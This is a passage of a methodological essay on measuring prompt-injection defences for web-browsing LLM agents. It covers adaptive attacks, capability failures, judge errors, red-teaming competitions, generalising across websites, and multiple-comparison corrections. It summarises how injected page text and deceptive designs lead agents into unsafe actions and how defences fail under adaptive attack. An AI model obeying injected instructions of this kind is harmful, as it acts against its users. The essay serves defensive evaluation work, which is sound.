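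Fixed attacks probably overstate the strength of some defences more than others, which can distort a ranking. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of ten defences on five models, found that fixed benchmarks often overestimate how well defences work. By contrast, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found no such weakness in Progent, a system that enforces rules on the agent's actions from outside the model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack reached only 2.6%. This is slight evidence, because the experiment used one weak model and one handwritten attack. If the pattern holds, a fixed benchmark would rank a detector with a 2% attack success rate above Progent, even though an adaptive attacker could beat the detector much more easily.

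### Agents too weak to be hijacked

An attack can also fail because the agent can't carry it out. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, separate this from defence by giving each attack task a harmless twin. If the attack tries to trick the agent into downloading a file, the twin removes the trick and simply asks the agent to click the download button. A failed attack counts as a successful defence only if the agent completes the twin. If the agent fails at both, the result is a *capability failure* and drops out of the calculation:

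$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attack successes}}{\text{attack successes} + \text{defence successes}}.$$

The benchmark has 505 attack tasks: 160 harmful requests from users, 158 prompt injections and 187 deceptive page designs. Wu and colleagues ran them on seven models, each with six versions of the software that connects a model to a browser. The table compares two of these versions. The last column, calculated from the other two columns, shows what the rate would be if capability failures were counted as safe.

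| Software | Tasks without a capability failure | Attack success rate | Rate with capability failures counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 61% | 20% | 12% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85% | 42% | 36% |

Agent-E is safer by either measure, but the correction changes by how much. Attacks succeed about twice as often on Skyvern 2.0 as on Agent-E with the correction, and would appear to succeed almost three times as often without it.

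The correction is incomplete if an agent's failures are partly random. Suppose an agent with no defence completes any given action 60% of the time. Out of 100 tasks, attacks succeed on 60 and fail on 40, on average, and the agent completes the twins of 24 of those 40. The formula counts those 24 as defence successes and gives 71% (60 out of 84), when the right answer is 100%. Dividing the attack rate by the completion rate on the twins would give the right answer in this example. Wu and colleagues checked a different weakness, the dropping of capability failures, by relabelling those cases in the most extreme ways, and the differences between models and between software versions remained highly significant.

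The study also included pages with no injected text or deceptive message, only an opportunity for the unsafe action, such as a credit card field in a course registration form. In the injection category, agents running on software called SeeAct took the unsafe action on 50% of these pages and on 49% of the pages with an attack. A detector of injected text can't prevent mistakes on pages that contain none, so its measured benefit depends on how many of those pages the benchmark contains.

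Lack of skill can distort rankings of models too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four agent safety benchmarks. One of these, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, the small Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm but the second worst at resisting injections on another benchmark, InjecAgent. Lack of skill may explain its good result on AgentHarm, though the study doesn't establish that. The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so their rankings can differ without any of them being wrong, but a developer can't substitute one benchmark for another.

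A third benchmark, R-Judge, has a simpler fault in its scoring rule. It asks models to label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. Adding more records of the same kind wouldn't correct this fault.

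### How judge errors shift a difference

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average,

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose a defence lowers the true rate from 30% to 15%, and the judge has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ in both conditions. The measured rates are 0.27 + 0.07 = 34% without the defence and 0.135 + 0.085 = 22% with it. The measured fall is 12 points instead of 15, and the defence no longer appears to halve the rate.

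Suppose the defended agent often quotes the injected instruction when warning its user, and the judge wrongly counts some of these warnings as obedience. If $f$ rises to 0.25 for the defended agent, its measured rate becomes 0.135 + 0.2125, or about 35%, so a defence that halves successful attacks appears useless.

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make them appear different. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. With 196 tasks per system, a standard test would wrongly find a significant difference 80% of the time, and with a thousand it would do so almost every time.

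Judge errors matter most for good defences. If 0.5% of attacks truly succeed, a judge that wrongly counts 0.5% of failed attacks as successes will roughly double the measured rate. Wu and colleagues had people check 672 of their judge's decisions on harmful user requests, and the judge's decisions matched theirs 99.55% of the time. That accuracy is excellent for measuring success rates around 30%, but it wouldn't be enough to compare two defences with rates below 1%.

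The errors can also grow under adaptive attack. An automated search that keeps whatever scores well will keep injections that fool the judge along with those that fool the agent. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. Scripts that inspect the final state of the environment, like those in WASP and AgentDojo, avoid much of the problem. Where only a language model can judge, the developer can have people label a sample from each condition, estimate $t$ and $f$ separately, and solve the formula for $\alpha$:

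$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{t - f}.$$

### Why a whole campaign is one trial

Kaur counts an expert's hundred connected probes as one trial. By that rule, the sample size under adaptive attack is the number of independent campaigns, not the number of attempts. For an automated attacker, a new campaign means restarting with a different random seed.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker launched more than 20,000 attacks over hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checks each reply before the user sees it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the attacks were independent. If they were, the 95% upper limit on the attack success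 rate would be 0.02%, but if they came from ten independent campaigns, the upper limit on the share of campaigns that succeed would be 26%. An engineer can also read the filter's code and work out what it blocks, which is a better reason to trust it than the number of attacks it stopped.

A failed campaign is informative only if the same kind of campaign usually succeeds against vulnerable systems. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign breaks 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failure cuts the odds that a system is vulnerable by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to cut the odds as much if vulnerable systems had a harm rate of 0.1% and acceptable ones 0.05%. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable systems, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

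Kaur therefore recommends a *positive control*, which means running the same campaign against a system known to be vulnerable. Without one, a strong defence and a broken attack give the same result. For example, *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against injections, ran an automated attack on the trained models and several alternatives. The attack mostly stalled because it never had a first success to learn from, so *RAISED* explicitly does not count the result as evidence of robustness.

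To rank defences by how often campaigns break them, a researcher can use the earlier sample-size formula with campaigns in place of tasks. If 90% of campaigns break one defence and 40% break another, about 11 campaigns against each are enough, though the formula is rough for such small numbers. If the rates are 90% and 80%, the researcher needs 197 campaigns against each.

Many designs fall somewhere between independent tasks and a single campaign. AdaptiveVPI adjusts its attack separately for each page, so each page is like a short campaign. CAISI tested its new attacks on many user tasks, but the attacks all came from one red-team exercise. Adding user tasks would measure more precisely how well those attacks work, but it would not show whether another team would have found better or worse ones.

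### What public competitions add

Public competitions recruit hundreds of attackers, more than any laboratory can easily recruit. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes for beating 40 challenges, and more than 500 participants collectively beat all of them. On a subset of the challenges, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the participants as a group. The 100% counts the group's best result on each challenge, so it doesn't show that a typical participant would do better than the search.

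The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, run by the security company Gray Swan, was much larger. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The attempts targeted only 41 scenarios, and the published rates cover 37 of them.

The attack success rate depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in every scenario. The per-attempt rate also depends on how many poor attempts the participants made, so it doesn't measure the model alone.

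The reported confidence intervals treat attempts as independent. For agents that use tools, the attack success rate was 4.82% (interval 4.68% to 4.96%). An interval that narrow implies about 90,000 attempts, but these came from at most 18 scenarios, or around 5,000 per scenario. If the intraclass correlation within scenarios were only 0.01, the design effect would be about 51 and the interval would widen to 3.8% to 5.8%. Attempts by the same participant are also related. One person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

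Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled participants had a large influence and that effort was uneven, but they note that most models faced 130 to 160 different attackers and that the order of the models stayed largely stable throughout. The gap between 0.5% and 8.5% is therefore probably real, while smaller gaps are doubtful. But the competition can't rank defences, because the organisers asked for providers' additional filters to be switched off.

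The successful attacks can be reused in a paired comparison. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of them against every model they could be run on, and success rates ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL. But a saved collection is again a fixed list, and the result depends on where the attacks came from. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, while those that had succeeded against Opus worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Most of the collection came from attacks on weaker models, which favours Opus.

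More attempts do little to fix these problems. An earlier competition, described in *Security challenges in AI agent deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues), had 1.8 million attacks, nearly seven times as many, but only 44 scenarios. Repeating the competition helps more if each round has new scenarios, as the Arena's organisers plan. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

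### The statisticians' reply

Even a valid measurement has sampling error, and adaptive tests usually have more of it because each task takes more resources, so fewer are run. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo tasks but adaptive attacks on only 40. For each defence, they took the success rates of the strongest fixed attack and the strongest adaptive attack. On one model, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Starting from a rate of 42%, a comparison of separate 40-task samples can reliably detect only a fall to about 15% or lower, whereas samples of 420 tasks would be enough to detect a fall to 33%.

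The small sample also makes the 20-point gap hard to interpret. If six attacks all have a true success rate of 30%, the highest of their six measured rates will average about 39% on 40 tasks and 33% on 420, assuming independent results. Testing the attacks on the same tasks, as was done here, reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it. He and colleagues also chose the 40 tasks from those on which the model was vulnerable. Part of the gap may therefore come from noise and easier tasks rather than better attacks.

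Research on validity also needs large enough samples. Wang and colleagues first compared seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between two of their safety scores, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation, positive or negative, of at least 0.5 in size.

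Whether to use more tasks or a better attack depends on how large the bias is. Suppose a developer can do 1,000 runs per defence, and an adaptive attack takes 13 runs per task, the most that AdaptiveVPI uses. The developer can then test 1,000 tasks with fixed attacks or about 77 with adaptive ones. For two defences with attack success rates around 30%, the standard error of the difference is 2 points with 1,000 tasks and 7.4 with 77. If the adaptive attack has no bias, it gives the more accurate comparison whenever fixed attacks understate one defence's rate by at least seven points more than the other's. A gap that large is likely when comparing a detector with a rule like Progent's. For two versions of the same detector, which probably share most of their weaknesses, the 1,000 fixed tasks may well be the better choice.

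## Whether the result is about these tasks or about new websites

People who disagree about how many tasks a comparison needs often have different claims in mind. When the developer in the running example says that the defence works, this could mean any of three things:

1. The defence lowered the attack success rate on these 84 tasks.
2. It would also lower the rate on new tasks on the same two websites.
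3. It would also lower the rate on websites that the developer never tested.

Readers of a benchmark result usually want to know about more than the tasks in the benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, notes that researchers report a score because they expect it to generalise beyond the items they tested. But each broader claim adds another source of error.

### Which variation counts as error

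Suppose a benchmark has $k$ websites with $m$ tasks each, and the developer runs each task $r$ times with the defence and $r$ times without it. Let $\sigma^2$ be the run-to-run variance of the difference between the two conditions on a single task. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance of the defence's true effect between tasks on the same website, and $\tau^2$ its variance between websites.

| The claim covers | What counts as error | Variance of the measured fall |
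|---|---|---|
| These tasks | Runs | $\sigma^2/kmr$ |
| New tasks on the same websites | Runs and tasks | $\sigma^2/kmr + \omega^2/km$ |
| New websites | Runs, tasks and websites | $\sigma^2/kmr + \omega^2/km + \tau^2/k$ |

This way of splitting up error comes from generalizability theory, a method used in language testing. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to language models that grade learners' English. In a simulated example with three grading models, the same scores have a reliability of 0.93 if the three models stand for all capable models, and 0.98 if the claim covers only those three. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim.

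The p-value of 0.017 is valid for a claim about these 84 tasks, even though they share websites and attack goals. The tasks are not being treated as a sample from a larger set, so McNemar's test requires only that the runs be independent. The developer achieves this by starting each run from a fresh copy of the environment.

The paired standard error of 5.4 points is too large for this claim because it includes differences between tasks as well as variation between runs. With one run per condition, the developer can't separate the two. If two thirds of the variance came from runs, the standard error would be 4.4 points, and the interval for the fall would be 6 to 23 points instead of 4 to 25. Running every task a second time in both conditions would let the developer estimate the actual split.

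NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US standards agency that houses CAISI, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for the second are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider universe. NIST also warns that the usual standard error, which treats questions as a sample, makes intervals for the fixed benchmark too wide.

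The interval for new tasks depends on whether they reuse the same 21 attack goals. If they do, 4 to 25 points is reasonable. If they come with new goals, the goals are a sample too, and the interval widens to about −1 to 30 points under the correlation assumed earlier for clustering. A developer who wants to generalise to other attacks on GitLab needs the wider interval, even if the agent never visits another website.

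### When websites are a sample

Economists face a similar choice when their data come from groups such as US states. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that correlation within groups is not enough to require clustered standard errors, contrary to the common view. They distinguish three sources of variation: which units are observed within each group, which groups are observed, and which units get the treatment. The third doesn't arise in the running example, because every task runs both with and without the defence. Whether to allow for variation in which groups are observed depends on whether the claim covers groups missing from the data.

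The paper's main example estimates the effect of college attendance on earnings from 2.6 million census records, grouped by state. The clustered standard error is about 23 times the ordinary one. But the data include every state, so there are no unseen states to allow for. A method that takes this into account gives a standard error about three times the ordinary one.

In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie and colleagues (2017) show the same thing with a simulation. They drew 10,000 random samples from a population of ten million units in 100 groups. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so the average effect was zero. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95% of the time. Clustered intervals were about seven times as wide and contained it every time, so they were wider than necessary. If the 100 groups had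 instead been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered intervals would have been correct. A researcher who saw only the sample could not tell whether the population had 100 groups or 1,000.

For agent benchmarks, the answer depends on which websites the agent will use. Let $q$ be the share of those websites that the developer tested. The extra variance from sampling websites is proportional to $1-q$, so the last term in the table becomes $(1-q)\tau^2/k$. If a company's agent uses only the company's own GitLab and forum, and the developer tested both, $q$ is 1 and the term disappears. If the agent uses ten internal websites and the developer tested five, half of the term remains. For an agent that browses the open web, $q$ is practically zero. Abadie and colleagues write that information about $q$ "must come from outside the sample".

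The argument for counting websites doesn't apply to every user. Two websites can be enough for a company that uses only those two, and a clustered standard error would then overstate its uncertainty. So no single confidence interval is correct for all of a benchmark's users.

The extra term also disappears if the defence has the same effect on every website. In the running example, the fall was 14 points larger on Reddit than on GitLab, but the standard error of that gap is about 11 points, so the gap could easily be chance. However, failing to find a difference between two websites is very weak evidence that the effect is the same everywhere.

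There are good reasons to expect a defence's effectiveness to vary between websites. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a sandbox that blocks any browser request the user task doesn't need. They tested it with scripts that carried out the 12 GitLab attack goals in WASP, as an agent under an attacker's complete control would. The sandbox blocked all 12. They didn't run the same test on Reddit, because most attack goals there involve phishing or harassment in comments. If the user task requires commenting, the sandbox has to allow comments, including harmful ones. A defence with a perfect result on GitLab could therefore do very little on a forum. Somebody also has to write a list for every new site of what each type of request does there.

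### What two websites can show

For a claim about new websites, each website provides one observation, the fall measured there. In the running example, the fall was 8.3 points on GitLab and 22.2 on Reddit, a mean of 15.3. The mean differs from the overall fall of 14.3 because it weights the two websites equally.

The standard deviation of the two falls is 9.8 points, so the standard error of their mean is $9.8/\sqrt{2} = 6.9$ points. Multiplying this by 12.7, the t multiplier for one degree of freedom (the number of websites minus one), gives the margin of error in the interval mentioned earlier, 15.3 ± 88 points. The p-value is 0.27, and the data are compatible with a defence that makes agents much easier to attack on most websites.

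The multiplier is so large because two observations can be close together by luck. With so few websites, the width of the interval is mostly due to chance. If successes on Reddit had fallen by four instead of eight, the defence would have looked worse, but its results on the two websites would have been more alike, and the interval would have shrunk to ± 18 points.

The table shows how quickly this improves if the mean and standard deviation stay the same. The last column is for the *sign test*, which uses only whether the rate fell or rose on each website. The arithmetic is the same as for discordant tasks in McNemar's test, so the p-value is lowest when the rate changes in the same direction on every website.

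| Websites | t multiplier | 95% interval for the mean fall | Lowest sign test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 15.3 ± 88 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 15.3 ± 24 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 15.3 ± 16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 15.3 ± 12 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 15.3 ± 10 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 15.3 ± 7 | 0.002 |

Adding a third website helps more than adding any later one. The t interval excludes zero with five or more websites, while the sign test needs at least six, and with six, all must agree. AgentDojo's four settings are therefore too few to pass a sign test, but AdaptiveVPI's ten websites could pass if at least nine agreed.

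The t interval needs fewer websites because it relies on a stronger assumption, that the defence's effects on different websites roughly follow a bell curve. This assumption is doubtful for a rule that blocks nearly every attack on some websites and none on others, and a handful of websites is too few to test it.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe more reliable alternatives to the usual clustered standard error. One is the *jackknife*, which calculates the standard error by leaving out one cluster at a time. In most cases they also recommend the *wild cluster bootstrap*. For an average fall across websites, it works like this:

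1. Assume that the defence has no effect.
2. Multiply all the differences on each website by either 1 or −1, chosen at random for that website.
3. Recalculate the average and its clustered standard error, and divide one by the other.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the result is at least as far from zero as the real one.

With two websites there are only four combinations of signs. The original combination and the one with both signs flipped give test statistics equally far from zero, so the p-value can't be below 0.5. This version of the bootstrap therefore also needs at least six websites to reach the 5% level. A wider range of random multipliers allows more distinct p-values, but the data still come from only two websites.

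With few clusters, it is also hard to estimate how much effects vary between them. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance in strictness between the three grading models is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore suggests reporting such intervals, using Bayesian methods, or treating the models as fixed and drawing conclusions only about them. For a benchmark with two websites, it is sensible to treat the websites as fixed and limit the conclusions to those two. A Bayesian analysis would give a narrower interval, but mainly because of its prior.

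No correction can account for a kind of website that never appears in the sample. If a defence works on every website in a random sample of two, the 95% upper limit on the share of websites where it fails is 78%. With a sample of ten, the limit is still 26%.

### Dividing a budget between websites and tasks

The variance for a claim about new websites also shows how to spend a budget:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\omega^2}{km} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kmr}.$$

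More runs shrink only the last term, and more tasks per website shrink the last two. Only more websites shrink all three.

Suppose, as before, that setting up a website takes as much work as writing 20 tasks, and that the developer has time for the equivalent of 400 tasks. That is enough for two websites with 180 tasks each, or ten websites with 20 tasks each. Let the defence's effect vary between websites with a standard deviation of 10 points ($\tau^2 = 0.01$), and let $\omega^2 = 0.08$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.16$, with one run per condition. These values are assumptions, chosen to be close to the running example.

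| Design | Total tasks | Standard error, same websites | Standard error, new websites | Typical 95% interval, new websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 websites × 180 tasks | 360 | 2.6 points | 7.5 points | ± 96 points |
| 10 websites × 20 tasks | 200 | 3.5 points | 4.7 points | ± 11 points |

The design with 180 tasks on each of two websites is better for a company that uses only those websites, but the ten-website design is much better for a claim about new websites, even though it has 160 fewer tasks. Its advantage is larger than the difference in standard errors, because using ten websites also lowers the t multiplier from 12.7 to 2.3. Running every task in the two-website design 100 times would only lower its standard error for new websites from 7.5 to 7.2 points.

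Kishore finds a similar pattern in the simulated grading data. Four gradings of each text give a reliability of 0.88 if they come from two models with two prompts each, and 0.84 if they come from one model with four prompts. Five runs of one model with one prompt give only 0.78, compared with 0.74 for a single run.

### Websites that nobody drew at random

A basic objection to all these calculations for new websites is that nobody sampled the websites at random. WASP uses GitLab and a Reddit-style forum because it builds on VisualWebArena, an existing test environment that includes copies of such sites. Miller's clustered formula assumes that the clusters, here the websites, were sampled independently. If they weren't sampled at all, it's unclear what the ± 88 points describes. On this view, a developer should report the result for the two websites and make no statistical claim about others.

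Supporters of the calculation can reply that it still shows how weak the evidence is for the broader claim about new websites. The calculated uncertainty is a minimum, as it is for WASP's hand-picked attack goals, and with two websites even that minimum is very large.

Both sides are right. A very wide interval is a good reason to reject a claim about new websites, but a narrow interval from ten hand-picked websites doesn't establish such a claim, because those ten may share something that helps the defence, such as clearly marked user comments.

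The design of a defence can sometimes provide better evidence about new websites than a sample can. The system built by Kolluri and colleagues blocked every attack on both WASP websites, with all four models. The main reason to expect the same elsewhere is that the system hides untrusted text from the model that plans the agent's actions. This depends on someone marking the right parts of the page as untrusted. It also depends on actions such as scrolling and hovering being harmless, which Kolluri and colleagues assume only for websites like Reddit and GitLab. A developer would have to check both conditions on each new website.

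The convenience result is even more specific to WASP. The system never needed human approval there, because an agent can post a fixed comment or upvote an issue without reading any untrusted text. On websites where the task depends on what strangers have written, the same protection may require people to approve some of the agent's actions.

Developers who need a result that applies to new websites could draw their test websites at random from an actual list. Meng and colleagues considered testing on a wide range of websites infeasible with the benchmarks available in 2025, and AdaptiveVPI has since raised the number of websites to ten. But a company that runs a browser agent could list the websites its users send the agent to, draw 20 at random, and build test copies of them. That list would be the population, $q$ would be known, and the interval would apply to the websites where the company's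 users need protection.

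## How to correct when many defences are compared

So far the developer has compared one defence with no defence. Most papers compare several defences, often on several models, attacks and websites. Ten defences, three models, two attacks and two websites give 10 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 120 comparisons with the undefended agent. If none of the defences had any effect, about six of the 120 comparisons would still be statistically significant at the 5% level.

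Published tables can be almost this large. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that checks each tool call just before it takes effect, using eight benchmarks and three model families. The paper reports 79 columns of attack success rates, and the defence has the lowest rate in 62 and ties for the lowest in 14. Chance is a poor explanation for such a consistent pattern, but it could easily explain a single column. If a defence were useless, about four of 79 tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

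For $k$ independent tests of useless defences, the probability of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^k.$$

The chance of at least one false positive is 40% for ten tests, 66% for 21 (the number of pairs among seven systems) and 90% for 45 (the number of pairs among ten). Half of these false positives will make a useless defence appear to increase attack success, so the chance that at least one of ten useless defences appears to help is 22%.

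### Three corrections applied to one list

Suppose the developer tests ten defences, A to J, on the same 84 tasks. Defence C is the one from the running example, and the other results are also invented. McNemar's test gives these p-values:

| Defence | Attacks stopped | New successes | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
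| B | 23 | 7 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| C | 17 | 5 | 0.017 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| D | 15 | 4 | 0.019 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| E | 21 | 8 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| F | 15 | 5 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| G | 13 | 4 | 0.049 | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| H | 7 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| I | 5 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| J | 8 | 6 | 0.79 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, the seven defences from A to G have significant results.

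The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a p-value must be at most 0.05/10 = 0.005 to count as significant, and only defence A meets this threshold.

*Holm's method* relaxes the limit as it goes down the list:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on.
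3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. That result and all later ones fail.

Defences A and B pass. Defence C fails, because 0.017 is above 0.0063, so D to J fail too.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* works from the other end:

1. Sort the p-values and give the one in position $i$ a limit of $i \times 0.05/10$.
2. Start with the largest p-value and move up the list until one is within its limit.
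3. Keep that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

The p-values for J, I, H, G and F are above their limits, but E's is 0.024 against a limit of 0.025, so A to E all survive. C survives even though its p-value is above its own limit of 0.015. If D and E had both had p-values of 0.03, C would have failed even with its own results unchanged.

### Which error each method limits

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set (or "family") of comparisons. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections both keep it at or below 5%. With ten useless defences, Bonferroni limits the chance of a false positive to 0.5% for each, so the chance of at least one is no more than the sum, 5%.

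Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, proved that the looser limits give the same protection. Suppose four of the ten defences are useless. The method can pass at most the six that work before it reaches the first useless one, so the limit at that point is at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four useless defences has a p-value below 0.05/4 is at most 5%.

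Holm's method therefore keeps everything that Bonferroni keeps, and sometimes more. In one of Holm's examples, four of ten effects are zero, four are very large and two are moderate. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's method 57%. Bonferroni is still useful for confidence intervals, which Holm's method can't make narrower. With ten comparisons, each interval has to be at the 99.5% level, and the interval for defence C's fall then runs from −1 to 29 points instead of 4 to 25.

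The *false discovery rate* is the average share of false positives among the significant results, counting the share as zero when no results are significant. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced it because controlling the family-wise error rate hides many real effects. If many papers used its procedure with a 5% limit, on average at most 5% of a paper's significant results would be false positives, but the procedure doesn't identify which ones.

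*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of methods for auditing language models, compared the corrections on data with planted effects. Holm's method flagged almost the same results as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of the results it flagged were real.

Benjamini and Hochberg recommend family-wise control when several new treatments are compared with a standard one and somebody will choose a single winner from those that pass. A company choosing one of ten defences to ship is in that position, because even one false positive could be the defence it ships. A research group deciding which defences to test with a resource-intensive adaptive attack can tolerate a few false leads, so controlling the false discovery rate suits it better.

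### Shared tasks and a shared baseline

The 40% chance of a false positive applies to ten independent tests, but developers usually compare every defence with the same undefended runs. If attacks happen to succeed unusually often in those runs, all ten defences will look better than they are.

*The use of complex clinical trials*, a review of medical trials that test several treatments together, describes how a shared control group lowers the chance of at least one false positive, raises the chance of two or more, and leaves the expected number unchanged. For ten useless defences that share one baseline run per task, a bell-curve calculation puts the chance of at least one false positive at 29%, instead of 40% with separate baselines, and the chance of two or more at 11% instead of 9%. Because false positives tend to occur together when the baseline is shared, three defences that all beat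 the same baseline are weaker evidence than three that each beat a baseline in a separate experiment.

Using the same tasks also makes the comparisons dependent, because defences with similar designs tend to stop the same attacks. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any dependence between the tests, although they can be stricter than necessary. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, and later work extended it to many kinds of positive dependence, which a shared baseline usually produces.

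Dunnett's test accounts for the shared baseline. In Holm's example of nine treatments and one control, the strictest threshold for the test statistic is 2.54 with Dunnett's test and 2.71 with Holm's method, so ignoring the shared baseline makes the threshold only slightly stricter. Extra baseline runs also help, since all ten comparisons use them. If run-to-run noise dominates, the most efficient split gives the undefended agent about three times as many runs per task as each defence ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$).

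Corrections for multiple comparisons don't fix p-values that are wrong to begin with. If tasks share attack goals, the developer has to account for that when calculating each p-value, before applying any correction.

### The cost in tasks

A stricter threshold requires more tasks. With a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors. This increases the factor in the sample-size formula 1.7 times, from 7.85 to 13.3. The table gives the tasks needed to detect a fall from 20% to 10% with 80% power in each comparison. The last column is for a paired comparison in which the defence never makes an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed.

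| Comparisons | Limit on the p-value | Increase in tasks | Tasks per defence, separate samples | Tasks, best paired case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | none | 197 | 71 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1.7 times | 333 | 120 |
| 45 | 0.0011 | 2.1 times | 421 | 152 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 2.4 times | 468 | 169 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3.1 times | 600 | 216 |

The first few extra comparisons increase the required number of tasks the most. Going from one comparison to ten adds 136 tasks per defence, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds 132.

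On an existing benchmark, the correction makes small effects harder to detect. With 84 tasks and a 30% baseline, correcting for ten comparisons raises the minimum detectable difference for separate samples from about 17 percentage points to about 21. McNemar's test then requires at least nine discordant tasks for a significant result instead of six, even if all of them favour the defence.

Sharing a baseline can save enough runs to offset the larger groups that the correction requires. *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* gives the example of a trial with two treatments and partly shared controls. The correction raises each group from 234 to 274 patients, but the whole trial still needs only 922 patients, compared with 936 for two separate trials. For agents, running ten defences and one shared baseline on 333 tasks each, with the correction, takes 3,663 runs.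 Ten separate experiments without the correction, each running a defence and its own baseline on 197 tasks, take 3,940.

### Whether to correct at all

If ten research groups each tested one defence, nobody would ask them to correct for the other nine, so it seems odd to hold one group to a stricter standard for testing all ten. Medical statisticians have argued about this for years. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* describes the question as whether a trial of several treatments should limit the chance of any false positive or be treated as several trials run in parallel. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that journals and regulators shouldn't require a correction when the treatments are distinct.

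Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether a model's system prompt changes how often it attempts forbidden tool calls. They gave six models a neutral prompt, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. They planned 18 comparisons in advance, one for each pair of prompts on each model. All 18 were significant at the 5% level, and 16 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction lowered the threshold to 0.0028. The other two had p-values of 0.007 and 0.017.

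Holm's method would have kept all 18 results, because once 16 have passed, the p-value limits for the last two are 0.025 and 0.05. Bonferroni discarded two results without giving any better protection against false positives.

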